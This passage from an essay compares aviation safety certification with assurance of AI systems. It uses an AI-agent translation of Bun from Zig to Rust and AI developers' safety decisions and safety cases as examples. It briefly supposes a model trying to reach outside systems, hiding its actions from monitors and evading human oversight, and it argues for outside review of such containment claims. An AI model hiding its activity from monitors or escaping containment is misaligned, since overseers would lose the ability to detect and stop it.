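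| Original Zig code | A record of what the old program did, which could help engineers write any missing requirements | A detailed reference for checking the Rust, but only after engineers had traced the Zig to requirements and reviewed it |
| AI reviewers | Useful extra checks | No credit as independent reviewers unless the manufacturer could justify relying on the model |

The tests are probably the strongest part of the evidence. They don't depend on which language Bun is written in, so the old and new programs had to pass the same ones. But the old program had passed them while it contained serious memory errors. Passing them again is good evidence that the translation preserved the behaviour the tests cover, but much weaker evidence that that behaviour is safe.

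Bun's old Zig code gives people some understanding of the new Rust code. The agents translated it file by file and kept the same structure, so an engineer who knows the Zig version should be able to find the matching Rust. But the Zig code shows only what Bun did, so a faithful translation will reproduce any mistakes in the design.

Sumner had two copies of the model review each change. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. These reviewers caught errors that the translating agents had missed. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but it asked a library to close a connection and release its memory later, when Rust would already have released that memory automatically. The program would have released the memory twice, which can cause a crash.

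This separation probably reduces an agent's bias towards its own work, but the copies share the same training and perhaps the same blind spots. At level A, a manufacturer that wanted to replace human reviewers with AI would have to qualify the model as a tool under DO-330 and reconsider the qualification whenever the model changed. That would be very hard with an unreleased model.

A manufacturer could plausibly reach level D by adding a reviewed set of requirements and linking the tests to them. The project's 6,502 recorded changes would help the manufacturer identify the exact version it tested. At level A, people would have to do much of the slow work that the agents let Sumner avoid.

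Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own copy and found signs that it used the Rust version, including the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released. Weeks of use without noticeable problems make a common fault unlikely, but they are poor evidence about rare faults.

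### Who judges the evidence

Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies produce most of the evidence about their own products, but a government agency decides whether that evidence is good enough. AI developers still make many of these decisions themselves. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quoted OpenAI saying it would delay its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI decided how much evidence was enough and started the run again on 28 August.

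Outside review of AI systems exists but is limited. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on results that OpenAI chose to share. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who say that companies largely certify themselves under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risks under that law and a Californian one. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used only inside the company just in some cases, for the risk that they might evade human oversight. The FAA, by contrast, gets involved while engineers are still designing an aircraft. The comparison therefore holds only in part, and it supports more outside review of AI, although the 737 MAX shows that outside review can fail in aviation too.

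In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. The next month, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

Suppose a developer had to argue that a training run won't seriously harm anyone outside the company. It might claim that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors will notice if it tries, and that staff can shut it down in time. Engineers could support the claims about access and shutdown with network diagrams and drills. The claim about monitors is harder to support because it depends partly on whether the model can hide what it is doing. An outside reviewer could see from this argument that safety rested mainly on containment, and could ask what would happen if containment failed.

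A safety case wouldn't help much if the company that wrote it also decided whether it was convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby made a similar complaint about the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2025, which relied on weak forms of testing and on adjusting the model itself. They compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Outside reviewers would need the power to stop a training run and enough access to notice if the model changed after the developer wrote the safety case, as MCAS changed after Boeing's safety analysis.
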